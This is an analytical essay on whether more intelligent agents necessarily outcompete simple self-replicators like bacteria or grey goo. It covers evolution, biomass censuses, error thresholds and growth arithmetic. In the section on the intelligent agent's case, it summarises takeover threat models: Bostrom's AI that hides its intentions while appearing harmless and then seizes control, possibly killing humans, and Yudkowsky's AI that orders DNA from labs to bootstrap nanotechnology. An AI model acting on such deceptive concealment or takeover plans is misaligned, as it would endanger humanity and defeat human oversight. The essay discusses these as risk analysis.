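# Does a more intelligent agent always outcompete a simpler self-replicator?

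## The question, and what it means to outcompete

Some things spread by copying themselves and do almost nothing else. Others model their surroundings, plan and act on their plans, which uses energy, matter and time that could have gone into making copies. The question of whether planners must always outcompete simple copiers comes up in evolutionary biology, in writing about nanotechnology and in the study of risks from advanced AI, where the usual worry is that a machine would displace humans because it was more intelligent.

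Two AI safety researchers have argued over this question. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical discussion of AI safety), David Krueger asked whether AI systems tend to become more "rational" as they become more capable, meaning more inclined to pursue goals by weighing consequences. He suspected that they need not, but thought this should not reassure people much, because something like "grey goo" could still wipe out humanity. Nanotechnology writers use that term for runaway machines that turn whatever they touch into more of themselves. Krueger's version was an AI consisting of a fixed set of responses, extremely well suited to conditions on Earth, with no model of the world and no planning procedure.

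In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how a powerful replicator could fail to be rational, and whether Krueger really worried about goo. Krueger said he did. He wrote that intelligence is "just one salient feature" of what lets a life-form outcompete others. He gave the example of a hypothetical goo that could use any matter on Earth and duplicated itself once a minute. He wrote that it would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day, setting aside some problems with transport and where the goo starts.

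Shah didn't dispute the example, but replied that AI developers are mainly trying to increase intelligence, not to build systems that replicate as fast as possible. He said that many things could outcompete humans in principle, and that he would change his plans only for one that will plausibly exist. He compared the goo to a buried ancient alien weapon that will explode tomorrow, though he granted that the goo was less absurd. Krueger answered that society rewards systems for being competitive at narrow, profitable tasks, which isn't quite the same as rewarding intelligence. He added that open-ended AI systems working in the real world might create replicators by accident or out of indifference, and that people might not notice fast enough.

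Krueger and Shah mostly don't contradict each other, because Krueger's claim is about which traits can win a competition and Shah's is about which competitors people are likely to build. Even if Shah is right about every AI company, the goo would double just as fast if it existed.

### Optimizers, replicators and overhead

In this report, an *optimizer* is an agent that models its surroundings and chooses actions that bring about its goal, whatever that goal is. A *replicator* is anything that makes copies of itself. Many things, including humans, are both, so this report compares optimizers with *simple replicators*, such as bacteria, which copy themselves without planning.

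A self-replicator can have many parts and still be "simple" in the sense used here. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces a design that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler published in 1986 for a self-copying molecular machine. He allowed a billion atoms for it, probably with a small computer on board. The machine reads instructions off a tape and moves its arms accordingly, with no model of the world outside.

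These definitions depend on how a thing works and leave open how well it competes. They have to, because if being a powerful replicator were enough to make something rational, a possibility Shah's opening question raises, the rational agent would win by definition. A similar problem affects an argument Krueger mentions in his post, which starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of some numerical score, its utility function. Some people take this to mean that rational agents are fitter in the evolutionary sense. Krueger thought the argument pretty weak, given the physical limits on communicating and processing information, and Shah called the theorem "vacuous" in this setting. Krueger's post helps to show why, since even rule-following behaviour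 counts as maximizing some utility function if one is willing to contrive the function. One could do the same for goo, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish an optimizer from a simple replicator or to predict which of them wins.

The remaining terms are about speed. A *growth rate* is how fast a population or a stock of resources multiplies per unit of time, and the *doubling time* is how long a growing population takes to double. For a population that starts at $N_0$ and has a constant doubling time $T$, the size after time $t$ is

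$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

and the growth rate is $\ln 2 / T$, or about $0.69/T$. *Overhead* is the energy, matter or time that goes into sensing, thinking and self-control instead of into copying.

A toy case shows why the overhead of thinking might matter. Take two populations that start equal and gather resources equally well. The first puts everything into copies and doubles every minute. The second uses a tenth of its intake for thinking, so its growth rate is a tenth lower and it doubles about every 67 seconds. After 82 minutes the first has doubled 82 times and the second not quite 74 times, which leaves the thinkers outnumbered by nearly 300 to 1. This assumes that thinking brings no benefit at all: no better food, no avoided disasters, no weapons. Nobody who expects the intelligent agent to win would accept that assumption, but the example shows that, to break even, the benefits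 of thinking have to make up for the lost tenth of the growth rate for as long as both populations are growing.

### One kilogram, doubling every minute

Krueger didn't show his working, but the sum is easy. The Earth has a mass of about $6 \times 10^{24}$ kg. One kilogram of goo that doubles every minute has a mass of $2^n$ kg after $n$ minutes, so it matches the Earth when

$$n = \log_2 (6 \times 10^{24}) \approx 82.3$$

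After 82 doublings the goo has a mass of $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ kg, slightly less than the planet's, and one more doubling takes it past the planet's mass. All 83 doublings take less than an hour and a half, so "less than one day" was a cautious estimate.

The starting amount hardly matters. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, puts the mass of a minimal self-copying nanomachine at around $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kg. Starting from one such machine instead of a kilogram adds 59 doublings, or about an hour.

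To meet Krueger's 24-hour deadline, the goo would need to double 82.3 times, or about once every 17 and a half minutes. Freitas gives the generation time of the fastest-growing bacteria as 15 to 20 minutes. By this arithmetic, a kilogram of these bacteria should reach the mass of the Earth in about a day, but this hasn't happened in the 3.4 billion years or more that microbes have lived in the sea.

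The formula leaves out everything a replicator needs besides itself. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler's machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds and has over 68 billion descendants after ten hours (36 doublings). But it floats in a bottle of chemicals, and Drexler says that such machines need materials, energy and instructions. Krueger's goo needs energy to rearrange rock, a way to reach rock that other goo hasn't eaten, and matter it can build with. Freitas sees obstacles to all three: ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run such machinery, a swarm drifting on the wind from one release site would take about a month to cover the globe, and living matter, the one material that supplies both carbon and fuel, makes up less than a billionth of the Earth's mass.

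A defender of Krueger could reasonably argue that this is no reason to reject the example, since the formula doesn't include intelligence. A copier can have a short doubling time because it is small, its food is everywhere, or it carries no equipment for doing anything else. While the food lasts, a modest advantage in doubling time grows into an enormous advantage in numbers.

### Four things that "outcompete" can mean

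Neither Krueger nor Shah defined "outcompete", and for the goo they didn't need to. Once it has eaten the planet it has the most copies and all the resources, and its rivals are gone. Most competitions stop well short of that, and then at least four meanings come apart:

- *More copies.* One side has more individuals than the other.
- *More resources.* One side holds or uses more of the available matter, energy or space.
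- *Control over the rival.* One side determines whether, where and how much the other grows.
- *Elimination of the rival.* One side survives and the other doesn't.

Bacteria and humans make a good test pair because they differ greatly in intelligence and counts of both are available.

By number of copies, bacteria far outcompete humans. The review *On the Pathogenicity of the Oral Biofilm* cites Flemming and Wuertz's estimate that the Earth holds about $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ cells of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes), compared with roughly 8 billion people. The bacteria inside human guts alone number $4 \times 10^{23}$, or around 50 trillion per person.

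Resources are harder to measure. One reasonable proxy is biomass, the amount of material a group of organisms has built into its bodies. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of earlier studies into a census. It estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans about 60 million, a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1. The bacterial figure is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, but even at the low end, bacteria outweigh humans by more than 100 to 1.

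That comparison is less decisive if crops count as a resource that humans hold. About 90% of the bacterial mass is deep underground, mostly in aquifers and below the seafloor, where cells live so slowly that the population takes anywhere from months to thousands of years to replace itself. Bar-On and colleagues put the rest, the bacteria of the land and the sea, at about 9 gigatonnes, and the crops that humans cultivate at about 10. They don't count crops as part of the human total, but someone who cares about resources might, and then humans are about level with the bacteria outside the deep subsurface. Humans are well ahead on other measures, such as movement. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies the mass of each group by the distance it travels in a year. The result is roughly 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres for humans, not counting their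 vehicles or freight, and much less than 50 for bacteria.

Humans do far better when measured by control, though mostly at the expense of organisms other than bacteria. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that livestock now outweigh all wild mammals about fourteen to one, and that the planet's total plant mass has fallen by about half since before civilization. Livestock also outweigh humans, 0.1 gigatonnes to 0.06, but it would be odd to conclude that they have outcompeted the farmers who keep them. An organism can be very numerous because another organism finds it useful. Human control over bacteria is patchy. People can culture some kinds and kill others, but they have almost no control over the ones beneath the seafloor.

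In terms of elimination, humans contributed to a wave of extinctions that wiped out around half of large land mammal species between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Humans and bacteria both still exist, so neither has outcompeted the other in this sense.

This comparison favours bacteria because it sets a single species against an entire domain of life. Humans compare much better with other single species. Bar-On and colleagues estimate the biomass of Antarctic krill, among the highest of any animal species, at about 0.05 gigatonnes, roughly the same as that of humans. Most bacteria also don't compete with humans for resources. A microbe in rock a kilometre down, for example, lives where humans don't. Still, the figures show that an intelligent species and a simple replicator can each come out ahead on the same planet at the same time, depending on how one defines outcompeting.

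### What "necessarily" commits one to

The claim that a more intelligent agent necessarily outcompetes a simpler replicator covers every such pair, in every environment where they could meet. A thousand wins for the more intelligent agent would not prove it, because a single sound counterexample would still disprove it.

For a counterexample to be sound, the agent must be more intelligent than the replicator, the replicator must get by without planning, the two must compete for something, and the agent must lose in whichever sense of "outcompete" is at issue. The situation must also be possible. The goo can be described without contradiction, so it works against the claim that intelligence wins as a matter of logic. If the claim is only that intelligence wins under the actual laws of physics, a goo that lives on "any matter on earth" is probably not a sound counterexample, for the reasons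 Freitas gives about energy. A goo that ate only living things might be one.

Bacteria are a real-world example of how greater intelligence doesn't guarantee more copies or, with the caveats above, more biomass. But I doubt that many people who expect intelligence to win mean it in either of those senses. They have *control* and *elimination* in mind, and the example of bacteria doesn't show whether intelligence wins in those senses.

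A defender of the universal claim can also narrow it, for example by requiring that both sides start with equal resources or that the agent has time to prepare. This is legitimate unless the added condition amounts to assuming that the agent is intelligent enough to win. Refuting the narrower claim then requires a counterexample that meets the added condition.

A single odd case does little to weaken a claim about what *usually* happens, but supporting such a claim takes evidence about how often different agents and replicators arise, in what surroundings, and with what head start. Shah's reply to Krueger, that developers aim for intelligence and not fast copying, is evidence of this sort. It gives good reason to expect intelligent systems to be the more common rivals, at least among things that people build on purpose. It doesn't cover things that nobody meant to build, such as Krueger's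 accidental replicators, but Krueger didn't estimate their probability or describe a particular way for one to arise. Freitas thought that nanomachines able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because the design problem is so hard. That judgement concerns hardware that has to digest every kind of living tissue, so it applies poorly to software, which can copy itself much more easily.

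## The case that the more intelligent agent wins

People who expect the more intelligent agent to win usually start with humans. In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an age of arms races in which one species grew shells, another evolved to crack them, and no species won outright. Then an animal with no armour, claws or venom evolved, and it eventually made steel, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky credits all of this to one ability, searching through chains of cause and effect for a way to do what looks impossible.

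According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom traces human dominance to a slightly larger set of mental functions than other animals have. He thinks a machine with a big enough lead over humans could take control in turn.

Neither of them was writing mainly about simple replicators. Applied to replicators, their view comes to something like this:

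1. An agent that models and plans finds better designs and strategies than copying and natural selection do, and finds them sooner.
2. The same ability works against any kind of rival, in any surroundings.
3. The agent gains more from thinking than it spends on it.
4. It can use those gains while the replicator is still small enough to contain or destroy.
5. It will choose to do so.
6. Therefore the agent ends up controlling or eliminating the replicator.

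### Redesign in one step

Yudkowsky gives numbers for the speed of natural selection in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, also from 2007. He uses a standard approximation for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread. If carriers leave $1+s$ times as many offspring as non-carriers, in a population of $N$, then

$$\text{generations to spread} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

A 3% advantage is large for a mutation, but a mutation with that advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The chance that it spreads at all is roughly twice its advantage ($2s$), or 6%.

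Adaptations with several parts take longer still. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. So A has to become common, over perhaps a thousand generations, before B has much chance of spreading. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can shape one part to fit another that doesn't exist yet, and can post the result for others to copy, whereas a new venom that evolves in snakes doesn't spread to foxes.

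This argument is strong for large animals but weaker for microbes, because the formula gives a number of generations, not a length of time. At 25 years per generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes get through them in under 11 days. A population of a billion bacteria, which fits in about a millilitre of dense culture, needs around 1,400 generations, or 19 days. Large populations also produce any given mutation more often, and bacteria can pass genes between species, so the point about snakes and foxes doesn't fully apply to them.

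An afternoon is still shorter than 19 days, but the engineer also has to build the thing and get it to work. Yudkowsky conceded in the same essay that humans couldn't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly.

The comparison is also between two ways of improving a design, but a replicator that is already good enough doesn't need to improve. Krueger's goo, if it were possible, would consume the Earth in 83 doublings, long before a 3% improvement could spread through the goo. Premise 1 looks true, but it matters most in contests that last long enough for the replicator's existing design to become inadequate.

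### Foresight, transfer and tools

Natural selection favours a trait only once conditions make it useful. Yudkowsky's example is a fur coat, which is little help to an animal unless its surroundings reliably turn cold. An intelligent agent can plan ahead and make the coat before the first winter. Similarly, it could stockpile a poison or seal off a food supply before a replicator arrives. Planning ahead only works for threats the agent has thought of, and a bad model could lead it to prepare for the wrong one.

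Planners can also carry skills from one area to another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can draw on both to design a dam with a honeycomb structure. This ability is the main support for premise 2. Bacteria that evolve resistance to one drug may still be vulnerable to heat, filtration or the loss of their food, and a planner can try each of these without waiting for its descendants to evolve a new way to kill them.

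The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence alone gives an agent this kind of power. In a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable rise in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't control them.

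If Davis is right, extra intelligence may help only past some threshold, or only in combination with other things, such as hands and language. One participant in the reading group suggested that humans are powerful because they are good at storing and passing on knowledge, and that this skill may not come from general intelligence. On either account, premise 2 holds for some intelligent agents but not others.

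Tools matter especially because a tool can itself be a replicator. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI improves its own software, learns to predict protein structures, and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, then uses the factories to build its own nanotechnology. Such an agent could do its thinking in one place and send out replicators that don't think, which is close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls strategy stealing.

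Yudkowsky presents this as a rough scenario, and each step would have to work in practice. DeepMind's AlphaFold program has since largely solved the protein-structure step, but nobody has built the molecular factories. The scenario also relies on laboratories, computers and a postal service that humans already run, so it is weak evidence about how an agent without them would fare against a replicator.

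### Striking while the rival is small

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to allow complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. An agent with one could form what he calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making body that no rival can challenge. In the takeover he describes, an AI improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and then acts openly, perhaps killing humans first so that nobody can oppose it.

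Acting early is even more valuable against something that keeps doubling. A kilogram of Krueger's goo weighs about a tonne after ten minutes and a million tonnes after thirty. The attack also has to be thorough, because destroying 99.9% of the goo sets it back by only ten doublings, or ten minutes. An agent that can't reach the last few copies has to keep attacking for as long as those copies have food.

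In *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), another session of the reading group, participants discussed how large a lead an agent would need. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one side a decisive advantage, particularly if it took others by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

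The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* says that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as the power to destroy. That safety would be hard to achieve against a replicator if some of its copies survived in hiding.

The historical cases support this side less than they seem to. One member of the reading group cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that many local people joined the Spaniards, who also brought diseases that they were immune to and their opponents weren't. Pathogens are simple replicators, so these conquests partly show what simple replicators can do. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for the risks of superintelligence,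 makes the usual claim that humans dominate the Earth by outthinking stronger animals. But it also lists rabbits in Australia and rats on islands, where fast breeding helped a small founding population overrun an ecosystem.

Premise 5 requires the agent to use its lead, which humans haven't always done. When the United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't use them to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's answer that many of the things that restrain humans in such a position may not restrain an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

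Yudkowsky argues that an agent with almost any goal can use more matter and energy, though he allows that someone could design an agent that chooses not to expand as fast as it can. Nearly any goal would also give an agent a reason to stop a goo that eats everything. But the agent may leave alone a microbe that neither threatens it nor uses anything it wants.

### Whether the thinking pays

These writers give premise 3 the least support, because they mostly discuss what intelligence can do and not how many resources it uses compared with copying. Yudkowsky does describe a possible world, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", where intelligence wouldn't be worth the resources. There, an agent that puts in an amount of thinking $w$ gets back only $\log w$, because most problems require searching an enormous number of possibilities, and the easy discoveries run out quickly.

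Chess programs behave somewhat like this. Each doubling of computing power lets a program search a little deeper and adds a roughly constant amount to its rating. If thinking worked this way in general, an agent that raised the share of its resources used for thinking from 1% to 2% would gain as much as one that raised it from 10% to 20%, with a tenth of the additional resources. A little thinking could then be well worth the resources even if a lot was wasteful, and a more intelligent agent could lose to one that planned just enough and used fewer resources.

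Yudkowsky expects large returns on intelligence. He argues that human ancestors became much more capable without taking exponentially more time to evolve, although he calls his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that humans could never spend the profits from farming or science on bigger brains and faster neurons, whereas an AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own software. These arguments support large returns, but they don't show that the returns exceed the growth an agent gives up to become more intelligent, especially before it can improve itself.

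### When the definition decides the answer

One way to avoid the question of cost is to define intelligence as success. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure for an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The agent's score is a weighted sum of these expected rewards over all computable environments with finite total reward, with simpler environments given more weight.

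Planning ahead raises an agent's score. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for 16 times the reward that resting would have given in that turn. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

If the environments used to measure intelligence include competitions for resources, and agents earn reward by winning them, then "the more intelligent agent wins" is nearly true by definition, because an agent that kept losing would, to that extent, be less intelligent. Legg and Hutter joke that if the test were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

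Even on this definition, the more intelligent agent doesn't win every time, because the score is an average across environments. Legg and Hutter rank a specialised machine modelled on the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that picks up basic patterns in many environments, although the chess machine would still win at chess. The ranking also depends on how much weight each environment gets. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects giving simple environments more weight, but welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions.

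The measure also deliberately ignores the resources an agent uses to think. Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence. But their highest-scoring agent, AIXI, weighs every possible future and can't run on any computer, so its score doesn't show whether an agent whose brain uses a lot of resources would outcompete a bacterium.

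The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same problem when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls being told that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. He concluded that he had defined intelligence as power. He thinks powerful people mostly owe their position to authority and trust, which let them get others to cooperate. A commenter replied that groups with more collective intelligence do generally get their way, given the opportunity. That may well be right, but it is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence beyond a definition of intelligence.

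A version that could turn out false has to measure intelligence separately from winning, as the capacity to model and plan, and count its overhead. The claim is then that an agent with this overhead will come to control or eliminate a simple replicator when the two start with equal resources. Suppose the agent spends a share $c$ of its intake on thinking, and thinking raises that intake by a share $b$. If both sides turn the rest into growth equally well, the agent keeps up only if

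$$(1-c)(1+b) \geq 1$$

An agent that uses a tenth of its intake for thinking needs to gather about 11% more than the replicator to grow as fast, and one that uses half needs to gather twice as much. The agent can also win while growing more slowly if it finds a way to destroy its rival before the gap in numbers becomes too large.

### Whether grey goo would need intelligence

Some people who worry about AI argue that grey goo could only wipe out humanity if the goo were intelligent. A simple replicator might use up everything in one place, they say, but people elsewhere would defend what was left, perhaps with replicators of their own. To kill everyone, the goo would have to handle unfamiliar materials, find the defenders and overcome each new defence. That takes modelling and planning, so if the goo won, it would be another example of intelligence winning.

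The case is plausible for a self-replicating goo that has to take varied resources from people who are ready for it. But a replicator can get past a defence without understanding it. A typical computer virus can't plan, and only repeats a trick that its author worked out. Defenders also need to prepare early, because a fast replicator with a small head start can vastly outnumber anything they build in response.

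Some replicators might not have to take anything from the defenders. Critics of the argument imagine an airborne mould that lives on carbon dioxide and water, and removes so much carbon dioxide from the air that the planet freezes. Nobody has shown that such a mould is possible, but it wouldn't need to plan or even detect humans. Saying that it had still "outsmarted" humanity would stretch the word to cover anything that beats a defence, and the claim that goo needs intelligence would then be true only by definition.

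## The case that the simpler replicator wins

A simple replicator uses nearly all its resources for copying. People who expect it to win think this advantage can outweigh the benefits of intelligence. Their main arguments are that selection removes whatever doesn't speed up copying, that long, complicated instructions collect more errors than short ones, and that an agent with a goal of its own has to use some resources on that goal, which leaves less for growth.

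### RNA with nothing to do but multiply

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Inside a bacterium, the RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA.

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) set up conditions in which RNA only had to copy itself. They put the RNA in a test tube with the ready-made copying enzyme and plenty of chemical building blocks, let it copy for 20 minutes, and moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a fresh tube. They did this 74 times and gradually cut the time per tube to 5 minutes, so the molecules that finished copying first were the most likely to reach the next tube.

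The RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, after less than 14 hours of copying in total, it had lost 83% of its length, leaving roughly 500 bases, the "letters" of RNA. It produced new RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original, and because each molecule was only 17% as long, it produced new molecules 15 times as fast. Shortening alone would account for a factor of about six, so Mills and colleagues suspected that the molecule had also become better at working with the enzyme.

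If selection acts on intelligence as it did on the coat genes, an intelligent lineage in steady, well-stocked surroundings should lose its intelligence. *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life* (Seoane and Solé, 2017) supports this for surroundings that have no pattern. In its model, organisms use up resources with each guess about the next bit of the environment and gain resources with each correct one. When every bit is independent of the last, an organism that looks for longer patterns can't do better than one that guesses a bit at a time, and it may use more resources.

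But the short RNA could only thrive in the tube. It could no longer make virus particles, so it couldn't spread from one bacterium to another, and it relied on the experimenters for its enzyme. The genes it dropped were unnecessary only because the experimenters did what those genes had done. Whether intelligence is unnecessary in the same way depends on whether the surroundings provide what a replicator would otherwise need intelligence to get. Neither version of the RNA could think, so the experiment shows how fast selection can remove what a replicator doesn't need, but not whether intelligence is unnecessary.

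The short RNA could still have been dangerous to the full virus. Mills and colleagues noted that it bound very strongly to the enzyme, and suggested using such molecules to interfere with the virus's copying. In an infected cell, such a molecule could use the enzyme that the full virus had produced. A simple replicator can therefore exploit a more complex rival even if it can't live alone, though it would lose its supply of enzyme if it drove the rival extinct.

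### Bacteria and the lower limit of complexity

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought the history of life gave little support to the idea that evolution favours complex creatures. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), he pointed out that all life was single-celled for five-sixths of that history. He said in a lecture that the present era should be called the age of bacteria, not of humans, mammals or insects, according to a report in The Dartmouth (*Gould discusses evolutionary bias*, 1996). That is right if one counts individuals, but plants are well ahead of bacteria by weight of carbon, according to the census by Bar-On and colleagues.

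Gould also had to explain why complex organisms exist at all. He argued that complexity has a lower limit, which he called the "left wall" in his 1996 book *Full House* (quoted in prof-pangaea's *Progress vs. Variation Part II*). Anything much simpler than a bacterium can't keep itself alive. Life began next to this wall, so even if change is random, life can only spread toward greater complexity.

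In a toy model of this process, many lineages start at the wall, and each gains or loses one unit of complexity per step with equal probability, except that a loss at the wall has no effect. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage is about 80 units from the wall, and about 3 in 1,000 are more than 300 units away. The most common position is still the wall. Someone who looked only at the most complex lineage at each point would see steady progress, even though nothing in the model favours complexity.

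*A Self-Replication Basis For Designing Complex Agents* (Karimpanal, 2018) reports a simulation with a similar result. Each agent is a list of numbers, and it may copy itself only if the list is an unbroken run of prime numbers starting from 2. Mutations add and remove numbers equally often. Short lists eventually far outnumbered long ones, and without intervention no list got past five primes before the population became too large to compute. The program reached longer lists only when it periodically killed off the short ones. This is a weaker illustration than the random walk, because most additions break the rule and kill the agent.

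*Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses Gould of deliberately misrepresenting evolutionary biologists as naive believers in progress. That charge concerns how he treated his colleagues, so the random-walk argument has to be judged separately.

A bigger problem is that Gould's argument fits badly with the argument from overhead. His drift works best if the benefits of extra complexity roughly equal its burdens. Suppose instead that complexity is a net burden, so that each lineage gains a unit 45% of the time and loses one 55% of the time. The population then settles at an average of only 4.5 units from the wall, and about two lineages in a billion are 100 or more units away. If brains and bodies mostly wasted resources, complex life should be much rarer than it is. Seoane and Solé also ask why not all life is single-celled, and they suggest that being able to predict the environment can make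 up for the burden of complexity.

Gould's argument weakens the claim that evolution generally rewards intelligence, but it doesn't show that bacteria beat complex organisms when the two compete for the same resources. Many complex organisms survived by living in ways that no bacterium could.

### How long a genome can survive copying errors

An intelligent agent usually needs a longer set of instructions than a simple replicator, and every extra instruction is another place for a copying error. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a set of instructions can get before errors destroy it, a result known as the *error threshold*.

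Take a genome with $L$ sites, and let $u$ be the chance of an error at each site whenever it is copied. The chance that a whole copy is perfect is

$$(1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

Now suppose that the original version leaves $s$ copies for every one that its mutants leave. Here $s$ is a ratio, so $s = 10$ means ten times as many copies. (In Yudkowsky's formula for the spread of a mutation, $s$ was only the excess over one.) Flawed copies don't help the original version survive. It keeps its place in the population only if its perfect copies still outnumber what the mutants leave:

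$$s\,e^{-uL} > 1$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the limit:

$$L < \frac{\ln s}{u}$$

With $s = 10$ and $u = 0.001$, the limit is $2.303/0.001$, or about 2,300 sites. A longer genome is replaced by its own mutants, even though the original copies itself ten times as fast as any of them.

A bigger advantage doesn't help much, because the limit depends on the logarithm of $s$. Raising the advantage from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to 4,600 sites. With an advantage of 3%, which Yudkowsky treated as large for a mutation, the limit falls to about 30 sites. The error rate matters much more, because making errors ten times rarer raises the limit tenfold.

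At one error per thousand sites, the 500-base RNA from the test tube would stay within the limit as long as it copied itself at least 1.65 times as fast as its mutants. Anything with a brain would be far over the limit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its genome is about 100 million bases long. Even if only one base in a hundred mattered, it would have a million sites that matter, more than 400 times the limit for $s = 10$.

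The worm can exist because its cells copy DNA much more accurately than this, proofreading each new strand and repairing mismatches afterwards. With one error per billion sites, the limit rises to 2.3 billion sites. Early life couldn't start with this machinery because the instructions for proofreading take up space, and a genome copied without proofreading may be too short to hold them. So the error threshold is a good reason to expect simple replicators to come first, and to do well wherever copying is unreliable.

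Digital agents can get around the limit even more easily. A program can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from its code, and discard any copy whose checksum doesn't match. Checking small blocks helps because almost no copy of a long program would be perfect on the first try. Suppose a program is a million bits long and one bit in a thousand is copied wrongly. The chance of a perfect unchecked copy is about $e^{-1000}$. If the program instead divides itself into blocks of 100 bits, adds a 32-bit checksum to each, and recopies every block that fails, it does about 50% more copying in total. Roughly one finished copy in three million would contain an error that the checksums missed.

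Such a check turns the error threshold from a barrier into another kind of overhead. An intelligent agent would have to cover this overhead with the resources its intelligence brings in. Ordinary computers have a much lower error rate than the one in this example, so the overhead would be very small for them.

The formula also compares a genome with its own mutants, not with an unrelated replicator. It can show that an intelligent lineage would lose its instructions over generations, in which case a simple rival might win by default. It does not apply to a single long-lived agent that protects its code and rarely copies itself.

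### Spending on something other than growth

An agent that has a goal other than growth must eventually spend resources on that goal. If it wants paperclips, for example, it has to turn some of its steel into paperclips instead of factories. A simple replicator doesn't have to divert resources from growth, and neither does a *pure expander*, an agent that values only growth and the use of resources.

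Suppose two agents each earn a continuous return of 10% a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests 90% and spends the rest on its goal, so its stock grows at 9%. If they start equal, the ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\frac{e^{0.10t}}{e^{0.09t}} = e^{0.01t}$$

After 100 years the ratio of their resources is $e$, or about 2.7, so the agent that spends on its goal has 27% of the combined total instead of half. After 500 years the other has about 150 times as much, and after 1,000 years about 22,000 times as much.

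Over the first century, the spender's stock grows about 8,100-fold and the other agent's about 22,000-fold. The spender ends up with a smaller share of their combined resources, but the calculation gives no reason to think it would be eliminated or controlled by the other agent. That would take, for example, a shortage that lets the larger agent starve the smaller one, or a fight that the larger one wins.

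An intelligent agent can make up the difference if it earns a higher return. Let $f$ be the share that it reinvests, $g_A$ the rate at which it would grow if it reinvested everything, and $g_R$ the replicator's growth rate. The intelligent agent grows faster only if

$$f \cdot g_A > g_R$$

A similar break-even condition to the earlier one for thinking applies to an intelligent agent with a goal, which has to make up for the resources it uses on both thinking and the goal. An agent that uses a tenth of the resources it gathers to think, and a tenth of the remainder on its goal, has 81% left for growth. It has to gather over 23% more than the replicator to stay ahead.

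The condition assumes that the shares and returns stay the same forever. A patient agent could put off spending on its goal until the competition is over, and then it would never fall behind the replicator. Spending on a goal may also earn back the resources it uses, as when people work better after a holiday. The argument is strongest when the agent can't postpone its goal and the competition has no end.

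### Art, happiness and selection

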